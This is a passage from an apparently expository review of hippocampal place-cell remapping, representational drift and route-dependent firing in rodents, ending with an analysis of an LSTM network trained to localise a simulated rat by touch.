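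The same change can also have different effects in different experiments. Anderson and Jeffery put rats in a square box that was black or white and smelled of lemon or vanilla. Changing the walls from black to white had left most fields in place in the earlier experiment, but here most cells changed their fields in ways that depended on the combination of colour and smell. One cell had a field in the black box with either smell, a shifted field in the white box with lemon, and no field in the white box with vanilla.

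### Eleven rooms

A brain that stores only a few maps might still use a different one in each of two rooms. Alme, Miao and colleagues (2014), in *Place cells in the hippocampus*, therefore recorded from seven rats in eleven rooms over two days. One room was familiar and ten were new. Each contained a black box one metre square, and the experimenters wheeled the recording equipment from room to room to keep its settings the same.

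Of the 342 cells, all in CA3, 39% were silent in every room, 30% were active in one room and 13% in two. The average population vector correlation was 0.08 between different new rooms, compared with 0.65 between successive sessions in one room. When the rats had visited other rooms in between, the correlation between two sessions in the same room was still 0.49. This reinstatement of the earlier activity pattern occurred even for rooms that the rats had first entered earlier the same day.

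The sets of active cells were not quite random draws. On average, a cell was active in 14% of the rooms. If every cell had had that same chance in each room independently, the number active in at least six of the eleven would have followed from the binomial distribution:

$$342\sum_{n=6}^{11}\binom{11}{n}\,0.14^{\,n}\,0.86^{\,11-n}\approx 0.6$$

Alme and colleagues found 21 such cells, which took part in the maps of many rooms. They fired more than the other cells and had larger fields, but the positions of their fields in one room were unrelated to those in the next.

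In 2025, Yagishita and colleagues recorded from CA1 and CA3 in rats that visited five rooms. Single CA1 cells had place fields in more of the rooms than single CA3 cells did, which agrees with the older comparison. The share of cells with place fields did not differ significantly between new and familiar rooms in either region.

These recordings show how quickly a rat can acquire a separate, repeatable code for a new room. Because the rat only had to chase crumbs, they do not show what else it had learned about the room. The correlations might have been the same whether the rat could plan a route between any two corners or merely recognise each spot.

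### The same cues at different stages of training

Experience can change how place cells respond to the same cues. Latuske and colleagues describe an experiment by Bostock and colleagues in which rats ran in a grey cylinder with a white card on the wall. When the experimenters moved the card round the wall, the place fields rotated with it. When they first replaced it with a black card, most fields kept their positions relative to the card. On later days, more and more cells had unrelated fields with the black and white cards, and once this had happened in a rat, it did not reverse.

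Lever and colleagues saw slower remapping between a square and a circular box. Many cells at first had the same field in both boxes, and over days the two firing patterns diverged, one cell at a time. One cell kept the same field in both for 19 recording days and then changed over the next two. Most cells still fired differently in the two boxes after more than a month in which the rats saw neither.

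The black card looked the same on the first day as on later days, so a fixed response to its colour cannot explain the delay. The hidden-state account can, since it predicts that two similar settings share a map until the animal has enough evidence that they differ. It fits the irreversibility less easily, because later evidence could in principle also lead an animal to treat the two settings as one.

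### Turning a square into a circle

Once a rat has separate maps for a square and a circle, experimenters can test it in shapes between the two. Wills, Lever and colleagues (2005), in *Attractor Dynamics in the Hippocampal Representation of the Local Environment*, first sped up the separation by using a square and a circle that also differed in colour and texture. By the end of the first day, 48 of 52 CA1 cells fired differently in the two boxes. The experimenters then rebuilt the circle from the same material as the square, so that only shape distinguished the boxes, and most of the cells kept their separate patterns. The results come from four of the six rats, because one had not remapped quickly and another did not carry its pattern over to the new circle.

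These rats then explored a series of octagons, from almost square to almost round. Of 33 cells, 28 switched abruptly from the square pattern to the circular one. They also switched together. In one rat, all but a few of the 17 cells with different patterns switched between the same two octagons. With five steps from square to circle, and each cell equally likely to switch at any of them on its own, $N$ cells would all pick the same step with probability

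$$0.2^{\,N-1}$$

which for 17 cells is about $7\times10^{-12}$. Wills and colleagues concluded that the cells act as an attractor network, in which the connections between cells pull any mixed pattern towards one of a few stored ones. The pull could be slow. In the octagons closest to a square, the pattern became more square-like over the first two minutes.

In two of the rats, the switch between maps did not always happen at the same shape. One rat used the square's map in the two squarest octagons during the first series and the circle's map in the same octagons during the second, and again all its cells changed together. The octagons were unchanged, so shape alone did not determine which map was active.

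Leutgeb, Leutgeb and colleagues (2005), in *Progressive Transformation of Hippocampal Neuronal Representations in “Morphed” Environments*, ran a similar experiment but got a different result. As a familiar square enclosure became a familiar circular one, the activity of the CA3 population changed gradually. Some single cells changed smoothly and others changed abruptly, at different points in the series. In CA3, the switching point also depended on whether the shape was changing from square to circle or from circle to square. This dependence on direction is called hysteresis and is common in attractor networks.

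The two groups had trained their rats differently. Before the test began, the rats in the study by Wills and colleagues had unrelated maps for the two shapes, while the rats in the other study had one map with different firing rates for each shape, as in rate remapping. *Place Cell Rate Remapping by CA3 Recurrent Collaterals* (Solstad, Yousif and Sejnowski, 2014) used a simulation to test whether this difference could be enough to explain the conflicting results. The model of CA3 had 18 units for each position and stored two contexts, square and circle. When the two contexts used entirely different units, the whole model switched at once. When they shared 12 of the 18 units, different positions switched at different points in the series, so the average over the room changed smoothly.

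The stored contexts still influenced the model's activity, even though the average changed smoothly. When Solstad and colleagues gave the model with shared units random context cues, its activity correlated at 0.66 with one of the stored contexts, while the cues themselves had correlated at only 0.38. The simulation can't prove that rat CA3 works this way, but it shows that a gradual change in average activity is compatible with abrupt switches that happen separately at each place.

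### Switching the lights

A rat usually walks or is carried from one room to the next, which gives its cells time to settle before the recording starts. In *Theta-paced flickering between place-cell maps in the hippocampus* (2011), Jezek, Henriksen and colleagues avoided this delay by changing the lights instead of moving the rat. They trained six rats in two boxes in a dark room. The boxes were identical except for their lights, and after several days of training the rats' CA3 cells had nearly unrelated maps for them. The experimenters then placed a rat in one box and, after 40 to 60 seconds, switched the lights to those of the other, so that everything the rat could see matched the other box.

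The experimenters analysed the response in single cycles of theta, a rhythm of roughly eight cycles a second in the rat hippocampus. For each cycle, they counted every cell's spikes and compared the pattern with the two stored maps at the rat's true position to see which it matched better. After the lights changed, the cells usually switched to the new map within about a second, then returned to the old one for one or a few cycles at a time. Cycles that matched the map for the other lighting made up 1 to 3% of the total before the lights changed and 10 to 15% in the first five seconds after the cells first switched maps.

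Only 1.25% of cycles strongly matched both maps, a smaller share than in 970 of 1,000 artificial data sets in which the cells behaved independently. Most changeovers included a cycle with too few spikes to show how long the change took, but where Jezek and colleagues could time it, the change often took a single cycle.

The lights indicated that the rat was in the second box, but its recent history and its sense of its own movement indicated that it had not gone anywhere. The alternation looks like competition between two answers to which box the rat is in. It also bears on the hidden-state theory, which explains partial remapping as a blend of maps. The maps could be taking turns, each active for a share of the cycles, rather than being active together. A rate map averaged over several minutes would show a mixture in either case. However, the rats were only foraging, so their behaviour did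 not show which box they took themselves to be in.

### Remapping without a change in behaviour

In a study reported in 2003, Kathryn Jeffery and colleagues trained rats on a spatial task that depends on the hippocampus and then altered the surroundings so that the place cells remapped completely. The rats continued to perform the task. If they had stored the goal as "the place where these particular cells fire", they should have been lost, because those cells now fired elsewhere or not at all.

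One explanation is that the new map became linked to the old goal very quickly, perhaps through cues that had not changed. Another is that other brain regions guided the rats. Marks, Yokose and colleagues (2022) write in *Neuronal Ensembles Organize Activity to Generate Contextual Memory* that animals without a working hippocampus can still learn to fear a chamber in which they received shocks, though they need more shocks or more sessions. Jeffery's rats had no such retraining, so for the second explanation to hold, the other regions would have to have learned the task already.

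Recognising a context can affect behaviour. An animal that receives a shock within about 24 seconds of entering an unfamiliar chamber does not learn to fear it, apparently because the animal has not yet formed a memory of the place. It does learn if it explored the chamber the day before. Marks and colleagues add that exploring a similar chamber instead can lead the animal to fear the wrong one. These experiments measured how long the animals froze but did not test whether place cells had remapped. Together with Jeffery's result, they suggest that rodents act on context, but that a complete change of place-cell map need not alter their behaviour.

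### Locked doors and new walls

Duvelle and colleagues found the opposite mismatch, in which behaviour changed but the maps did not. In their four-room maze, the locks were at the top of the doors, where a rat could see them only by rearing up. Otherwise, a rat had to push a door to find out whether it was locked. The locks let the experimenters change which rooms were connected without moving a wall.

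Five rats learned within the first quarter of a session to push less on locked doors than on open ones, and they kept avoiding those doors after the experimenters had unlocked them. To avoid mistaking a change of route for a change of map, Duvelle and colleagues compared only the periods when the rats were searching for food inside a room. On days with one locked door, 13 of the 261 place cells they recorded changed in the pattern expected if place cells signalled connections. At least as many changed between two sessions with all doors open. Of 56 cells with a field close to the locked door, three fitted the pattern. The experimenters could also use maps made before a door was locked to work out the rat's position afterwards, with no significant loss of accuracy.

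In an earlier study, Alvernhe and colleagues (2011) put a barrier across a path and found that place fields near the detour remapped. Duvelle and colleagues point out that a barrier also adds a wall and changes how the animal moves, and either can alter nearby place cells on its own. The locked doors did neither, at least during foraging. The two results are compatible if the cells near the detour responded to the barrier as an object or to the rats' new movements, rather than to the lost connection.

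The locked-door result also counts against the successor representation, which predicts that place-cell firing changes when a passage closes. Duvelle and colleagues leave open the possibility that such changes might appear when animals repeat the same routes, which their rats did not do. They recorded only from CA1, and in another experiment CA3 cells had remapped far from a newly opened shortcut. Information about which places are connected could therefore lie in CA3, in a different region, or in the order in which place cells fire together.

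### Identical compartments

Place cells sometimes fail to distinguish different places. Duvelle and colleagues describe earlier experiments with four identical compartments that all faced the same way, in which most place cells fired at the same spot in each compartment. In one of these experiments, the compartments opened off a single long corridor. A rat could have told them apart by tracking its own steps along the corridor, but apparently this was not enough to give each compartment its own map. When the experimenters turned one compartment black, the cells remapped there but kept their fields in the others, so remapping can affect one part of an environment at a time.

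Rats also had difficulty in a task that required them to tell such compartments apart, which agrees with the recordings. Duvelle's four rooms all had the same shape, yet most cells had a different firing pattern in each. The median correlation between rooms was 0.10, compared with more than 0.5 in the experiments with repeating fields. A likely reason is that the doors of her rooms faced different directions, so a rat entered each room at a different angle. Similarly, most units in the simulated agent of Raju and colleagues responded differently to each room only when the rooms faced opposite ways. Smells left by the rats, landmarks outside the maze and the demands of the task might also have helped the rats' cells distinguish Duvelle's rooms.

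### Several maps of one unchanged place

Remapping can also occur when the experimenter has changed nothing. Sheintuch, Geva and colleagues (2020) found in *Multiple maps of the same spatial context can stably coexist* that the mouse hippocampus can hold several stable maps of the same place. An observer who saw one map replace another might well conclude that the mouse had entered a different room.

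Similar switches occur in the medial entorhinal cortex, a separate region that supplies much of the hippocampus's input. *Remapping in a recurrent neural network model of navigation and context inference* (Low, Giocomo and Williams, 2023) summarises recordings that Low and colleagues published in 2021. Mice ran along a virtual track whose landmarks and rewards stayed the same, yet large numbers of entorhinal cells switched together between distinct maps of the track, often keeping one map for several laps. The switches did not line up with particular positions, landmarks or rewards, but they tended to coincide with brief drops in running speed. The maps also had matching geometry, with positions arranged in corresponding order. Because these were not place cells, the recordings do not show what the hippocampus was doing at the time.

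Low and colleagues suggest that the drops in speed mark a change in the animal's state, such as its arousal or engagement in the task. This would still be a change of context as Marks and colleagues define it, since their definition includes hunger, stress and other internal states. On that definition, remapping in a rodent is best understood as a sign that the animal's brain has classified the present situation as a different one. The classification draws on cues, past experience and probably internal state. It can change while the animal's behaviour stays the same. Learning that two rooms are no longer connected need not change it.

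The broad definition could also make it impossible to disprove that remapping follows context, because an unexplained switch could always be attributed to an unseen change in the animal's state. To test the idea, an experimenter needs a measure of that state that does not come from the recorded cells and that predicts when the map will change. Running speed is a candidate, but a correlation between speed and remapping does not show which came first, since a mouse might slow down because its map has just changed.

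## Rodent recordings: how stable place fields are and how far they depend on the route

The recordings from mice on virtual tracks showed that one map can abruptly replace another in an unchanged place. Place cells also change slowly, over days and weeks, in a room that stays the same. This slow change matters for stable tuning, the other half of the proposed signature.

*Time and experience are independent determinants of representational drift in CA1* (Lee and Brandon, 2023) describes the traditional view, which neuroscientists held for decades, that the hippocampal map stays stable for weeks and even months. The usual evidence was a 1990 study in which Thompson and Best followed single cells in rats and found that their place fields stayed in the same location for months.

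Electrode recording favoured that result. Experimenters recognise a neuron from day to day by the shape of its spikes, so they cannot distinguish a neuron that has stopped firing from one that has slipped out of the electrode's range. Both drop out of the data, and the cells that remain after a month are only those that kept firing.

### The same cells over 45 days

Calcium imaging largely removes this bias. Experimenters give neurons a protein that glows when the cell fires and calcium flows in, then watch the tissue through a microscope. They recognise each cell by its position, so they can tell that a cell that glowed on Monday and Friday was still there on Wednesday, even though it stayed dark that day.

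Lee and Brandon date the discovery of representational drift, a gradual change of tuning while the environment and the behaviour stay the same, to an imaging experiment of 2013. Four mice ran back and forth on a familiar 84 cm track in ten sessions over 45 days, each carrying a microscope that weighed less than two grams. About 31% of the 2,960 CA1 cells were active in any one session, but the active set kept changing. Some 57% of the cells were active in only one or two sessions, and 2.8% were active in all ten. If each session had drawn its active cells at random, the share active in all ten would have been

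$$0.31^{10}\approx 8\times10^{-6}$$

which is less than one cell in the whole sample. A small core of cells was therefore far more dependable than the rest.

Turnover was greater still among cells with place fields. A cell that had a field in one session had about a 25% chance of having one five days later, and about a 15% chance after 30 days. But the fields that returned had hardly moved. Their median shift was 3.5 cm, compared with a median field width of 24 cm.

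A decoder fitted to one day's activity could therefore still estimate the mouse's position on another day, with a median error of between about 7 and 13 cm for gaps of up to 30 days. The decoder had an advantage because it used only cells with fields on both days, which nobody could have identified on the first day. The glowing protein also missed many single spikes, so some of the "silent" cells may have been firing sparsely.

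Later recordings differ on how much place fields move. In *Hippocampal ensemble dynamics timestamp events in long-term memory*, only about 7% of cells were active on every day of the experiment, but cells with fields on several days typically had them in the same place, much as in the 2013 recordings. *Single-Field Evolution Rule Governs the Dynamics of Representational Drift* describes fields that move as well as form and vanish. The amount of change also varies between laboratories. *Distinct place cell dynamics in CA1 and CA3 encode experience* reports an average correlation of 0.49 between a CA1 cell's fields on different days in a new environment, whereas a study with similar methods had found about 0.2. One suggested reason is that the environments differed in complexity.

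### What survives the turnover

*The representation of context in mouse hippocampus is preserved despite neural drift* reports that, by some population measures, maps of the same environment on different days differ as much as maps of two different environments. Correlations alone may therefore not distinguish drift over time from a change of room.

Yet the maps of different rooms remain distinct. In *Hippocampal ensemble dynamics timestamp events in long-term memory*, the correlation between mice's maps of two familiar environments stayed the same over days, although many of the cells in each map changed. *The representation of context in mouse hippocampus is preserved despite neural drift* reports that the environment's identity could still be decoded over 32 days because the drift was orthogonal to the neural representation of that identity.

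Suppose, for example, that two numbers summarise the activity of the whole population. At first the pattern is (1, 0) in room A and (−1, 0) in room B. A month later, it has drifted to (1, 3) in room A and (−1, 3) in room B. Room A's pattern has moved 3 units, which is more than the 2 units between the rooms on either day. But the first number still identifies the room, so a readout that uses only that number does not have to change.

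Drift may also preserve the relations between places within one map. Sylte (2026), in *Representational Drift in Hippocampal CA1 Is Geometrically Preserved*, makes this case for the hippocampus, and *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex* describes earlier evidence of the same kind from single regions of the cortex. There, the change between sessions resembles a rotation of the population's activity. If $x$ and $y$ are the patterns for two places and $Q$ is a rotation, then

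$$\lVert Qx-Qy\rVert=\lVert x-y\rVert$$

so every neuron's tuning can change while the distance between any two patterns stays the same.

A decoder fitted before the rotation would still fail after it. This may be what happened in *Drift and Stability in Memory-Related Activity of Hippocampal Neurons*, where decoders located the animal accurately within a session but not across days. Brain regions that receive hippocampal input would have the same problem, unless they adjust along with the hippocampus or rely on something that doesn't drift. One candidate is which cells fire together, which *A manifold neural population code for space in hippocampal coactivity dynamics* proposes as the code for space, independent of the cells' place fields. In its six mice, which explored a cylinder and a box over three weeks, place fields were stable within a day but unstable across days.

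### Time, experience and behaviour

Both time and experience accumulate as a mouse revisits a track, so either could change its place fields. Geva, Deitch and colleagues (2023), in *Time and experience differentially affect distinct aspects of hippocampal representational drift*, separated the two by letting mice explore two familiar environments, one every two days and the other every four. Over the same period, a mouse therefore visited the first environment twice as often as the second, and the same number of visits spanned twice as much time in the second.

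The cells' activity levels changed with elapsed time, and where they fired changed with experience. The changes in spatial tuning were specific to each environment and largely independent of the changes in activity. Lee and Brandon describe a companion study in which Khatib and colleagues looked for drift within a single day and found that the amount of active exploration, rather than elapsed time, predicted how much the CA1 map changed.

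Older electrode recordings are consistent with the effect of time. Mankin and colleagues recorded rats' place cells in the same box in eight ten-minute sessions over two and a quarter days. *Do hippocampal pyramidal cells respond to nonspatial stimuli?* recounts that firing rates in CA1 moved steadily away from those of the first session, while the fields kept their locations. CA3 changed less over the same period, so stability, like remapping, depends on the region.

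But "experience" is a loose category. Lee and Brandon point out that an active animal inevitably varies its behaviour, so experience and behaviour are hard to separate, even though both research groups checked for several behavioural differences. A mouse might also smell something new in the room or run a little faster than the day before. If such differences caused the drift, the cells would simply be responding to changes the experimenter hadn't noticed.

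*Hippocampal representations drift in stable multisensory environments* (2025) measured the stability of place fields in virtual reality. According to Simmons (2025), in *Memories Of Places "Drift" In The Brain*, mice ran on a treadmill surrounded by five screens, while a nose cone supplied a constant scent of pine and white noise covered other sounds. The experimenters could also compare runs at the same speed. Of 391 place cells found in six mice on the first day, 164 (41.9%) had the same fields on the fifth. If the rate of loss was constant, about 20% of the cells that still had their original fields lost them each day.

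The senior author, Daniel Dombeck, had expected the strict controls to reduce drift, but differences in the sensory environment or behaviour had no detectable effect on the rate of drift. The best predictor of a cell's stability was its excitability (how readily it fires). Live Science's *Memories aren't static in the brain* gives a much lower figure for stable cells, but its 5 to 10% is the share of all recorded cells that fired consistently in every round.

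The controls held constant what reached the mouse's eyes and nose, but not what it attended to. *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift*, a 2026 study of vision, found that a change in how an animal samples a scene can produce drift-like activity without any rewiring. The paper argues that the same should apply to the hippocampus, though this remains a prediction. The study also does not rule out drift that arises within the brain.

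*The dentate gyrus controls hippocampal representational drift* (GoodSmith, Madar and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence that a brain circuit controls part of the drift. Inhibiting cells in the dentate gyrus, a region upstream of CA1 thought to help animals distinguish similar experiences, markedly reduced drift in CA1 while mice revisited familiar virtual environments. The drift was concentrated around the transitions between episodes instead of building up evenly. Both findings fit Dombeck's suggestion that drift helps the brain store similar visits as separate memories.

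Another explanation treats drift as a side effect of learning. *Representational drift as the consequence of ongoing memory storage* (2025) argues that drift is inevitable because a memory system with limited connections has to overwrite part of what it holds whenever it stores something new. It fits a network model of this process to recordings from mouse hippocampus. However, Elyasaf, Rubin and Ziv, in *Novel off-context experience constrains hippocampal representational drift*, found that new experiences elsewhere slowed drift on a familiar track, whereas the simplest version of this account predicts that they would speed it up. Overwriting may still contribute to drift, but the account has to explain why learning in one place would protect the map of another.

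If rodents have a map, then drift, whatever its cause, means that a map does not require stable tuning curves. This applies mainly over days and weeks. Within a session, place fields are usually steady enough to measure, so drift is a weak reason to credit a network with a map if its tuning disappears within a single episode. Nobody yet knows how much drift a map can tolerate, because, as Lee and Brandon note, the effect of drift on memory and behaviour is largely unexplored.

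### Fields that depend on direction

A place field can be stable from day to day and still depend on how the animal reaches that place. This is easiest to see on a straight track, where a rodent passes each spot in only two directions. In the 2013 experiment, about 12% of the active cells had a field on rightward runs, and about 12% had one on leftward runs. About 20% had a field in at least one direction, so few had fields in both.

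In an open box, where the animal crosses each spot from all sides, place cells usually fire whichever way it is heading. The hidden-state theory of Sanders and colleagues may explain this, because in their model shuttling back and forth favours two states and foraging favours only one. The same cell could then look directional on a track but not in a box, without any difference in what the hippocampus can represent.

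Firing that changes with the animal's direction is, by itself, poor evidence of route memory, because an animal that turns round also sees a different view. For this reason, Duvelle and colleagues leave directional cells out of their review of splitter cells. To separate the effect of the route from that of the view, an experimenter needs a stretch of path that the animal crosses in the same direction on different journeys.

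### Splitter cells on a shared stem

Wood, Dudchenko and colleagues (2000), in *Hippocampal neurons encode information about different types of memory episodes*, recorded from rats that alternated between left and right turns in a T-maze and so ran up the same stem on every trial. Two-thirds of the cells fired differently on left-turn and right-turn trials, even after allowing for the rats' speed, heading and exact position on the stem.

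Duvelle and colleagues report that without those allowances, the share would have been 94%. A rat that has just come from the right may run closer to one side of the stem, and a cell that responds to the nearby wall would look like a splitter cell. *Trajectory-modulated hippocampal neurons persist throughout memory-guided navigation* reduced this risk in mice by defining the stem as only the part where the paths from the two sides had merged.

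Also in 2000, Loren Frank and colleagues found a much weaker effect on a W-shaped maze. After similar controls, 16% of place cells fired differently depending on where the rat had come from, and 3% depending on where it was going. Across the studies that Duvelle and colleagues review, typically between 10% and 60% of the place cells active on the shared stretch fired differently on different routes.

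Training may account for some of this range. Experimenters who used barriers to force the correct turn while the rats were learning tended to find many splitter cells, and those who didn't often found few, though there are exceptions. The rats could learn from the barriers that left and right trials are different situations. The barriers could also cause local remapping that persists after they are removed.

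The number of splitter cells is also weak evidence of whether the hippocampus is guiding the animal. In one experiment that Duvelle and colleagues describe, 41 to 44% of cells split on the stem in a version of the task that rats could perform without a hippocampus. When the experimenters added a delay before each run, rats needed the hippocampus to perform the task, but only 4 to 15% of cells split on the stem. Cells did distinguish the trials during the delay, so the hippocampus may hold the memory until the run begins, and another region may then control the turn.

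### Routes and destinations

On an ordinary T-maze, each route leads to its own destination, so a splitter cell might represent either one. To separate the two, Grieves, Wood and Dudchenko (2016), in *Place cells on a maze encode routes rather than destinations*, built a maze with four partly overlapping routes from a start box to three goal boxes. The two middle routes ended in the same box. A cell in the start box or on the first stretch should fire alike on both middle routes if it represents the destination, and differently if it represents the route.

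Of 48 CA1 cells with a clear preference, only two treated the two middle routes alike and differently from the outer ones. Grieves and colleagues count the other 46 (95.8%) as route-dependent. But 15 of those singled out an outer route, and they could have been responding to either the route or the goal, because each outer route had its own goal box. Without them, 31 of the remaining 33 cells (94%) favoured a single middle route, which still supports the conclusion that most cells were route-dependent. The population as a whole also distinguished the two middle routes.

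The task may have encouraged this. A transparent barrier closed one middle route at a time, so the rats had to know which was open as well as where the food was. As in the T-maze, a correct model of the task would distinguish the two cases. When Grieves and colleagues trained other rats without the barrier, most settled on one of the middle routes and largely ignored the other, which suggests that rats prefer to learn a few routes even when they have a choice.

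The cells distinguished less between the routes once the rats reached the shared goal box, where the route taken no longer mattered. Their firing there after one middle route correlated at 0.5 with their firing there after the other, higher than for any pair of different boxes.

Route coding can also develop on top of a more general map. In *Hippocampal CA1 neuronal ensembles efficiently discriminate routes during foraging- and homing-like task*, Altamira-Camacho, Lopez-Hidalgo and colleagues (2026) followed five mice that ran through a Y-maze for water and back to the start. For the first two days, activity on the shared arm was similar on trips to the left and to the right. It then diverged and was still distinct on days 18 to 21. As the mice grew familiar with the maze, a single decoder for all trips became less accurate, and separate decoders for each kind of trip did better. From the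 third session, activity in the start box predicted which arm the mouse would choose.

Neuroscientists credit rats with a map, yet many of the rats' place cells carry information about the route, so route coding in a network is not in itself evidence against a map. Stronger evidence would be activity that still differed between routes where the route no longer mattered. The rats' place-cell activity did converge in the shared goal box, although smells and other cues inside the box could have produced some of the similarity. The rats ran only the four routes they had practised, so the recordings do not show whether they could have found a fifth.

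## The LSTM localisation network whose units remapped

Place cells recorded on practised routes may reflect the route, a map or both. Kanitscheider and Fiete's simulation avoids this problem because its rat wandered at random and had no route to practise. They released the work in 2016 and presented it in 2017 at the machine-learning conference NIPS (now NeurIPS). To learn how a brain might solve SLAM, they trained a network on the problem instead of designing a circuit by hand, then examined its hidden units much as a physiologist examines neurons.

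### A rat that knows the walls only by touch

The simulated rat can't see or smell anything. At each step, the network receives noisy estimates of the rat's speed and heading. When the rat occasionally touches a wall, the network also receives a rough distance to the wall and the angle at which the rat meets it. All walls feel the same, so a touch could have come from many points along one wall, or from a different wall. The amount of noise follows the estimates of Cheung and colleagues, who calculated how quickly rodents should get lost in the dark.

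Each room is a polygon with ten corners at random distances from the centre. These distances average 1 m in the single room used for the simplest task and 33 cm in the other tasks, where rooms are about two-thirds of a metre across.

The recurrent layer has 256 LSTM units. Each carries both a stored value and an output from one step to the next, so the hidden state consists of 512 numbers. Two further units estimate the rat's coordinates by taking weighted sums of the recurrent units' outputs $h_t$:

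$$\hat x_t = w_x\cdot h_t + b_x,\qquad \hat y_t = w_y\cdot h_t + b_y$$

Training adjusted all the weights to reduce the squared error of these estimates. Kanitscheider and Fiete trained separate networks on three tasks:

| | One known room | 100 known rooms | A new room in every trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Random and unknown | Fixed and known | The origin from which the network measures position |
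| Required output | Position | Position and identity of the room | Position |
| Average distance from centre to corner | 1 m | 33 cm | 33 cm |
| Training trials | 5,000 | 250,000 | 300,000 |

The network for 100 known rooms has 100 more output units, one per room, whose activities are converted into probabilities that add up to one. It was trained on about 2,500 trials per room. Kanitscheider and Fiete then tested each network on 1,000 further trials with new random paths and, in the third task, new rooms.

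### Measured against a particle filter

Their yardstick was a particle filter, a standard program for estimating position when the evidence is ambiguous. It keeps a large number of guesses, called particles, and moves each one according to the rat's reported movements plus some random noise. When the rat touches a wall, the filter gives particle $i$ a weight that depends on how well the touch fits its position $x_t^{(i)}$ in a room with map $M$:

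$$w_t^{(i)} \propto P\big(z_t \mid x_t^{(i)}, M\big)$$

It then copies the particles with high weights and discards those with low weights. It needs many particles because the possible positions often stretch along an arc or fall into several separate clusters.

In the one known room, the network's error fell sharply over about the first five wall contacts. Its accuracy matched that of a 1,000-particle filter with a perfect floor plan throughout. Path integration alone did far worse, because it could not determine where the rat had started and its error kept growing. Kanitscheider and Fiete also tested a program that kept a single guess and corrected it at each wall, much as older brain models do with a single bump of activity. The program's error fell at first and then rose steadily.

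The network's success suggests that it represents more than a single best guess of its position. Kanitscheider and Fiete also used linear regression on the network's hidden units to predict the filter's uncertainty, and could predict both the variance of each coordinate and the covariance between the two. The hidden state therefore contained information about how reliable the position estimate was, although the network has no particles and its updates are deterministic.

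With 100 known rooms, the position error first grew, as in path integration, and then dropped after a few wall contacts revealed which room the rat was in. Several rooms had substantial probabilities early in a trial, and fewer did as the rat explored. After 200 seconds, the network identified the room correctly in close to 100% of trials. Once it had done so, it located the rat as accurately as a filter given the right floor plan from the start. This resembles the process that Sanders and colleagues propose for the hippocampus, with wall contacts as the cues to the room.

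For this task, Kanitscheider and Fiete also ran particle filters that had to infer the room. According to the 2016 text, the network performed about as well as such a filter with 10,000 particles. One of the paper's three anonymous reviewers wrote that the plotted results instead showed the network matching a filter with 4,000 particles (NIPS, 2017). The conference abstract gives no number, so the 10,000 figure is best treated as Kanitscheider and Fiete's own reading of their results.

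Both counts make the network look more economical than it is. A layer of 256 LSTM units has four sets of recurrent connections, one for each of the three gates and one for the new content, which comes to

$$4\times256^2 = 262{,}144$$

recurrent weights, all available for storing what training has taught it about the rooms. A similar problem affects another of their comparisons. They calculated that an older, hand-designed attractor model would need 175,000 neurons to handle 100 rooms, and a reviewer replied that one LSTM unit can probably compute more than one neuron of that model.

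However, the filter can rule out the correct room too early, a mistake the network seems to avoid. If the filter divided 10,000 particles evenly among 100 rooms, each room would get 100, and a few misleading touches could eliminate all the particles for the correct room. Kanitscheider and Fiete found that even with 10,000 particles, the filter sometimes settled too early on the wrong room. The network took longer to decide and was more often right.

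New rooms are the most important test of whether the network holds a map. There, its error was about 50% higher than that of a filter given each room's exact shape from the start. But its error was much lower than that of path integration or of a simple filter that used only the distribution of positions across all such rooms. So the network was doing more than assuming that the rat was probably near the middle of an average room.

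The 50% gap is hard to interpret, though. Part of it is unavoidable because the network does not know the room, and part may come from poor inference. Comparing the network with a filter that had to learn each new room by touch would have separated the two, but Kanitscheider and Fiete compared it with uninformed filters only on the 100 known rooms. Another reviewer complained that they had not compared it with the best SLAM programs of the time either.

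### Fields in the middle of an empty floor

When Kanitscheider and Fiete plotted the activity of hidden units against the rat's position, they found place fields that reappeared on a second set of random walks through the same room. Away from the walls, the network receives only speed and heading, which can be the same anywhere on the floor, so place tuning there has to come from its memory of earlier movements and contacts with the walls, not from a view.

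A field that reappears could still depend on the route, as in any split-half test. It is unlikely to depend on the last few steps, because a unit that fired only on arrivals from the west would fire only while the rat was heading east, and the hidden units had little or no tuning to heading. But it could depend on something earlier, such as which wall the rat last touched, and detecting that would require sorting the visits by that event.

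The network trained on 100 rooms remapped globally. Some units were active in one room and not in another, and units that were active together in one room were not active together in the next. The network trained on a new room in every trial also remapped globally in rooms it had not been trained on, with all its weights fixed. In both networks, hidden states were similar across trials in the same room, but Kanitscheider and Fiete describe them as randomised between rooms.

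The randomisation can't be complete, however, because the two position units use the same weights in every room. Let $h_A$ and $h_B$ be the average hidden outputs at the same coordinates in rooms A and B. If the network locates the rat correctly in both, then

$$w_x\cdot(h_A-h_B)\approx 0 \quad\text{and}\quad w_y\cdot(h_A-h_B)\approx 0$$

Remapping can therefore change almost everything about the pattern except these two weighted sums, just as representational drift can leave the identity of a room readable. The remapping also preserves geometry between maps, but the output layer's design required this, so it isn't evidence that the network learned a general scheme for space by itself.

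The return of the pattern in a new room also differs from reinstatement in a rat. A rat returns to a room changed by its first visit, but the network retains nothing between trials, because the trials are independent and its weights are fixed. Its pattern recurs because similar wall contacts produce it again. An experimenter who compared only the two rate maps could not tell a remembered map from one the network had generated afresh.

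A few units were highly selective for position, but many were hardly selective at all. Units with low selectivity in one room tended to have low selectivity in the others. In the network for 100 rooms, the less selective units tended to have stronger connections to the outputs that identified the room. Kanitscheider and Fiete compare some of these units to "context" cells in the hippocampus, which respond more to the situation than to the place.

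### The network that had learned one room

In a control reported by Kanitscheider and Fiete, a network that had learned to localise itself in one room had stable place fields there, but showed neither stable tuning nor stable remapping in new rooms. This suggests that stable fields and remapping do not arise automatically in every trained LSTM that receives movement signals.

This is the pattern to expect from a memorised room. The network's weights link wall contacts to the corners of one polygon. In a different polygon, the same corrections would move its estimate to the wrong place, and which wrong place would depend on the wall the rat touched first. Averaged over many walks, the units would have no consistent fields. The control also shows why a researcher should record from a navigation network in buildings outside its training, since in its own room this network's stable fields looked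 like those of the other two.

The argument depends heavily on this control, but the evidence for it is limited. Kanitscheider and Fiete report the result in one sentence and don't plot the data. Besides having less varied training than the new-room network, the one-room network had 5,000 trials instead of 300,000, its room was three times as wide, and it had to find its position from an unknown start. A network trained for 300,000 trials in one small room, with position measured from the starting point, would be a cleaner comparison. Variety is still the most plausible cause of the difference, because extra training in one polygon does not reward a network for learning to handle others.

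### A label for the room, or its layout

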